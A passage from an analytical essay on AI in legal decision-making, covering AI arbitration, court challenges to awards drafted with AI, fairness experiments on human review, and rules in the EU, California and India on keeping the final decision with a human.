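The second step is a safeguard because each party knows its own case and can spot a missing argument. Bridget McCormack, who led the association when the system was launched, told Feiner that parties also liked feeling heard. But the parties don't see the draft award, so if the system summarises a warranty correctly and then misapplies it, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final.

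The arbitrator sees the machine's analysis of an issue before giving her own. In the Spanish experiment with witness statements, wrong assessments did more harm when people saw them before making their own. The association could have arbitrators record a provisional view of each issue before seeing the analysis, although that would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

The association's published results concern speed and cost. In its early tests, cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. It has also forecast that cases will take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75 now. That reduction of 40 to 50 percent would be about twice the one in the tests.

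These figures don't measure whether the awards are right. The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the system as with another human. That would be encouraging if the arbitrators had decided the cases before seeing the system's answer. If they saw it first, they may have agreed partly because it influenced them. Feiner's article does not report which came first or give a rate of disagreement.

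The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Good experiences may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it.

### Consent and the lack of appeal

Arbitration is easier to automate than court proceedings because its authority comes from the parties' agreement. Unlike a defendant in court, two building firms in arbitration can choose who decides their case and by what procedure. They may sensibly prefer a quick, cheap decision to a slower one that is slightly more likely to be right. American courts must generally enforce such agreements as written. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had approved,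 according to Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

The association expects to extend its AI arbitrator to employment and consumer disputes. Many employees and customers agree to arbitration in standard terms that they can't negotiate. If companies could add agreement to AI arbitration to those terms, their employees' and customers' consent wouldn't protect them from a poor system.

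The same agreement makes errors hard to correct. The loser of a court case can usually appeal and argue that the judge misread the law, but a party to arbitration has normally given up that right. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts can cancel an award on only a few grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and they generally can't examine his reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Law he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to cancel an award.

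These limits make it especially hard to correct an error that a model repeats in every case, such as misreading a common clause. The losing parties cannot appeal on the ground that the reading was wrong, and because arbitration is mostly private, they may never learn that others lost for the same reason.

### Challenges to awards

The first American challenge over an arbitrator's suspected use of AI ended without the court deciding the issue. In April 2025, a consumer named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel an award after he lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, summarises his allegations. He alleged that the arbitrator had produced the 29-page award within 15 days over the Christmas holidays, and had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting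 to finish before a trip. He also alleged that the award contained claims about the games industry that did not appear in the evidence.

LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph. According to the petition, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), ChatGPT cited awkward and repetitive phrasing as signs of AI. That is poor evidence, since people also write awkwardly and chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. The claims in the award that came from outside the evidence were more serious, although an arbitrator could have added them without AI. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without weighing any of this, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and involved too little money for a federal court.

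A Canadian challenge to an arbitral award succeeded in April 2026. A care provider in Montreal had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) lists the authorities he relied on: an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases.

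Quebec courts, like American ones, can't cancel an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The judge, Martin Sheehan, therefore rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was illegal. But he accepted that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen a person to decide their case and were entitled to have that person do the reasoning. Because every authority behind the award was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his role to AI and failed to check the result, so he cancelled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

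Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes a different account that Jeanniot gave to a trade publication. He said he had reached and written the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and trusted them without checking. If this is true, the AI did not choose the winner, but Sheehan's decision is still persuasive because Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had looked for real authorities and found that they supported the other side.

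They might also have supported him. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim, so a new arbitrator could dismiss this claim again. The reviewing court cancelled an award that may well have been correct, but it would have had to leave a wrong one in place if the arbitrator had reasoned badly from real cases. Such review protects the parties' right to a human decision-maker much better than it protects them from mistakes.

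The case appears to be the first in which a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Other courts may require more before setting aside an award. In England, the losing party must show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, according to Mayer Brown, so a challenge could fail if the result would have been the same without the false citations. Sheehan also said that minor use of AI, or false references on a less important point, might not justify setting aside an award.

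Invented citations made the problem in Quebec easy to prove. Legal journalist Caroline Simson asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (2026) how anyone could detect over-reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who signs a model's draft unread may produce an award with genuine citations and plausible reasons. The losing party would have little evidence of this, and the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations makes it hard to find more.

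The American Arbitration Association is better placed to find out, because arbitrators edit the draft in the same system that produces it. Without identifying the parties, it could publish how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded. It could also plant errors in test drafts and report how many the arbitrators catch.

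## Public views and legal rules on leaving the final decision to a human

The Quebec court cancelled Jeanniot's award without considering whether his decision was correct, because the parties were entitled to have a person decide their case. Many people with no legal training also seem to prefer a human judge. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people considered a machine judge less fair than a human one. The difference could affect compliance with the law as well as the courts' reputation, since people obey the law partly because they believe its procedures are just.

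The researchers also varied whether the parties had a hearing and whether the decision came with reasons they could follow. Both features made a machine judge seem fairer and could partly offset the disadvantage of not being human. People also seemed to prefer human judges partly because they expected them to be more thorough and accurate. A court that used a machine could win back some approval by offering features that busy courts leave out, such as hearings. The Utah judges in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment set bail without them.

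### How people rate a hybrid procedure

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested hybrid procedures in two further experiments with 7,651 participants. People rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The researchers assigned people to these versions at random, according to a University of Hong Kong summary of the same title. They also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

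Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say eliminated the gap, even when the human's review was brief.

That result is an average. The hybrid procedure removed the whole gap among White and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals. The experiments don't establish why. Black liberals may have heard more about the dispute over COMPAS, or may have less faith in the judge who is supposed to correct the machine. Either doubt would have some basis, since judges in Virginia and Kentucky departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

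A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants saw the decision as less fair when they were told it came from an AI alone.

### Why a fairness rating is not evidence of accuracy

The participants in these experiments rated a procedure from a description. They could not tell how often it produced the wrong result, so their ratings do not measure its accuracy.

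Suppose an algorithm gives the wrong recommendation in 20 of 100 bail cases. One judge studies every file, corrects 12 of the errors and wrongly reverses 3 good recommendations, leaving 11 wrong decisions. Another judge glances at each file and corrects one error, leaving 19. If people responded as Chen and colleagues' participants did, they would consider both procedures about as fair as a human judge working alone, even though the second judge barely improves on the algorithm.

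Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a court can make a flawed algorithm acceptable to the public by adding a person who barely checks it. A court that wants public approval has little reason to pay for a thorough review if the public rates a brief one just as highly.

The participants weren't necessarily mistaken. Some may have assumed, perhaps wrongly, that even a hurried judge would step in if something were badly wrong. Others may have cared less about accuracy than about having a particular person answerable for the decision, which even a brief review can provide, at least formally.

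### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion in *State v. Loomis* has greatly influenced American law on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

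Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process because he could not examine the secret formula, the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway.

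The court also limited how judges may use the score. A judge may consider it, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It can't be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must include written warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about how it rates minority offenders.

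It is hard to check whether a judge has kept to these limits. Asking a judge for independent reasons ensures that she gives some, but not that they produced the sentence. A judge who gives a longer sentence because of a high score can usually find enough in the criminal record to justify it, and she may not know that the score influenced her. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' votes differed sharply between the two defendants, yet none of the written reasons mentioned the defendants' character.

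The warnings are accurate but don't explain how a judge should use the score. A judge learns from them that the score may be less reliable for some defendants, but not by how much or in which direction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

### The European Union's AI Act

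The AI Act classes many AI systems used in courts as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Point 8(a) of the official list, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. *Recital 61*, part of the act's official explanation, gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for this classification. Under the recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity.

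A system can still be high-risk under the EU AI Act if a human checks its output. The European Commission gives the example of software that drafts small-claims decisions from structured case data and legal templates. It is high-risk, and none of the act's exceptions applies, because a draft is so close to the decision itself.

Article 14 of the act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

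These duties do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For the systems listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Systems already on the market by then may get a grace period, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

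The same regulation softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The change is modest because Article 26 still sets a separate requirement for overseers. But training had a large effect on how judges in Pakistan used their chatbot, so courts would be unwise to treat training as a formality.

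### California's SB 574

California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for the state's new laws. An analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), attributed the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on AI's mistakes.

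The law forbids arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. LaPaglia, who suspected that his arbitrator had used ChatGPT to add claims about the games industry, would have had a clearer complaint under such a rule.

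It is uncertain whether the American Arbitration Association can still offer its AI arbitrator in California. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, predicted that the bill as then drafted would make the system "virtually unusable", and the final law kept the ban on delegation. The system analyses each issue and drafts the award before a human arbitrator signs it. Whether this counts as delegation depends on whether the law's phrase "decision-making process" covers weighing the arguments or only the final choice. The law defines generative AI but not delegation, and its new section on arbitrators doesn't specify whether a breach is a reason to cancel an award.

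Lawmakers also removed two duties during the bill's passage, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show. One would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The other would have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award, whatever tools they had used. The final law requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI in documents they submit to a court, but it places no matching duty on judges. It only requires the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to revisit its standard on the subject.

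### India's draft rules

India's proposed rules are stricter on some points than anything in Europe or California. The Supreme Court of India released its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) in June as a draft for public comment, and later extended the comment deadline to 15 July. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft in late November. Once final, they would take effect in each part of the court system only when its chief justice issued a notice.

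The draft would bar courts from using AI to estimate the chance that someone will flee or reoffend, to assess eligibility for bail, or to rate a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax the ban. AI could help with legal research, translation and summaries. Courts could use it in adjudication or sentencing only if a human reviewed its output, and the judge would have to treat that output as advice and evaluate the question independently.

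A ban on scores protects defendants from a faulty formula, but a judge deciding bail still has to estimate whether the defendant will come back to court. Studies in New York and elsewhere suggest that many judges do this poorly. Indian judges may be better or worse at it than the judges in those studies. The draft would take away one way for courts to find out, because it also bans predicting an accused person's future conduct for any purpose in a court process.

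On language models, one regulation in the draft requires an officer to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but lets her skip the check if she records her reasons in writing. Another regulation creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI and requires written reasons for restricting a tool. A judge could therefore have to explain why she did not use a system or, if she used it but had no time to check its output, why she skipped the check.

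Some Indian courts have adopted stricter rules on their own. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) reports that the court's April policy prohibits AI in any form of decision-making and in preparing judgments, but allows it to help with research and drafting. The policy text reproduced by TaxGuru warns of "gradual over-reliance on AI" and "less use of human mind". A judge who asks AI for a summary of the case law and pastes it into her judgment would be close to the line between permitted and prohibited use.

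### Whether the last word catches errors

All four sets of rules rely on a person to reject the machine's output when it is wrong. To do so, she has to notice the error, know enough to correct it, and be willing to depart from the advice. The rules mostly deal instead with her legal authority to disagree, which judges have nearly always had.

Authority alone does not improve results. Let m be the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she mistakenly changes. After her review,

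error rate = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)f

Her review reduces errors only if

c/f > (1 − m)/m

To reduce errors when a machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases, a human reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and more than 19 times as likely if the machine is wrong in only 5 percent. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 5 percent of the right ones would lower the first machine's error rate from 20 percent to 14, but raise the second's from 5 percent to 7.25. So a more accurate machine requires a reviewer who is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, although it gives her less practice at finding mistakes.

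Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not meet this test when they overrode a risk score. The problem also occurs outside the courts. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites an experiment in which AI models were substantially more accurate than radiologists, yet giving radiologists access to the models did not improve diagnoses on average, because the radiologists followed the advice in the wrong cases.

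None of the rules requires a court to measure c or f. The Indian draft comes closest, since it provides for testing a system in a controlled environment before full use. But the listed criteria, such as accuracy, reliability and explainability, describe the system and not the judge who uses it. The draft also requires an assessment of the "mechanisms" for human review, which a developer could satisfy by showing that a review step exists. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a Canadian policy brief, makes a related criticism of the debate about fairness. It argues that examining the model alone can't establish whether its use is fair, because human judgment and institutional rules shape how its output is used.

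Article 14's reference to automation bias at least identifies the right problem. Unfortunately, the laboratory evidence suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk estimates with Yiling Chen, criticised such rules in detail in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people are unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore make matters worse, because they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and if the decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

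*Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The court knew that the formula was secret and that nobody had validated it locally, but it let judges use the score, largely because they could still disregard it. Judging by Chen and colleagues' experiments, the public may be just as easy to reassure.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. For a court, this could mean planting errors in test files and publishing how many its judges caught. The proposal's weakness is that hardly anyone has this kind of evidence. Applied strictly, it would have stopped nearly every system described so far, including some that may help, and left judges to decide unaided without requiring similar proof from them.

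People who defend human oversight often reply that someone must be accountable. A party can appeal against a judge's ruling, and a judge who misuses a tool can be disciplined, whereas a formula can't. But accountability is fair only if the person could have prevented the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. No Dutch probation officer could have noticed that OxRec's two formulas had been swapped. The Indian draft would place accountability for an AI-assisted decision "exclusively" on the officer who made it, and would not let the officer use a hallucination or an opaque system as an excuse. That gives officers a strong reason to check citations, which they can do, but it doesn't help them find a fault in the code. The draft still holds suppliers accountable for the accuracy of their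 systems, although a defendant would probably find the judge much easier to challenge.

Others rely on the right to reasons. An article in the Indian legal publication SCC Online calls reasons the heart and soul of a judicial order and argues that a decision without them is arbitrary. The author fears that AI threatens the human thought behind them. Reasons let the losing party see why she lost and find grounds for appeal, and a chatbot's draft can do that as well as a judge's if it is accurate. Reasons are also supposed to show that somebody thought about the case. A well-reasoned judgment is much weaker evidence of such thought once a model can write a fluent justification for either side, as GPT-4o and other models did with the same appeal.

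The reply most relevant to accuracy is that a human can see facts the tool lacks. A formula based on nine recorded facts cannot account for a threat made to a witness that morning. Green doesn't deny this, and the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used such information well. But the rules let every judge override the tool, whether she has learned something new or simply dislikes the defendant's manner. The reply is also weaker when the tool is a language model that has read the whole file, because the judge then has an advantage only if she learns something at the hearing or reads the file more carefully.

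### Being judged by a person

Two further arguments for leaving the decision to a human don't depend on accuracy. The philosopher Antony Duff describes punishment as communication, in which a community tells the offender that he did wrong and hopes that he will accept it. On this view, a machine could pick the right number of months and still fail to punish properly, because it can't blame anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike a model, a judge who sends someone to prison could in principle stand trial one day, and knows something of what the sentence means.

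These arguments can't be tested by counting errors, but they have limits. They are strongest when a court condemns someone, and much weaker in a dispute between two building firms over a late invoice. They also depend on the judge making a real decision. If the judge signs a machine's draft unread, the offender gets little of the dignity of a human procedure. Anyone who accepts these arguments should therefore want far more than the brief review that satisfied most of Chen and colleagues' participants.

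The main answer is that inconsistent punishment also fails to treat people with respect. The federal judge Marvin Frankel, whose book *Criminal Sentences* (1973) helped lead to the sentencing guidelines, called judges' almost unchecked power over sentences "terrifying and intolerable". Suppose two men with the same record commit the same robbery, and one gets two years and the other five because they were assigned different judges. The second man was heard by a person who could understand his situation, but it is hard to see how that justifies the extra three years, or how the judge could explain them to him.

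In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq finds the case for a general right to a human decision-maker weak and suggests that people might instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Such a right would offer little protection unless someone checked the calibration, which the Dutch probation service failed to do for seven years.

Equal treatment also requires treating different cases differently. A machine fails to do this if it refuses both a claimant who files a day late because she was in hospital and one who files a year late. A person is more likely to notice the difference, but is also more likely to notice differences that shouldn't count, which is how the sympathetic war criminal did better than the unsympathetic one. Someone who values human judgment for its own sake has to accept some of this bias, which harms defendants who happen to make a bad impression,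 in order to keep the ability to recognise differences that matter.
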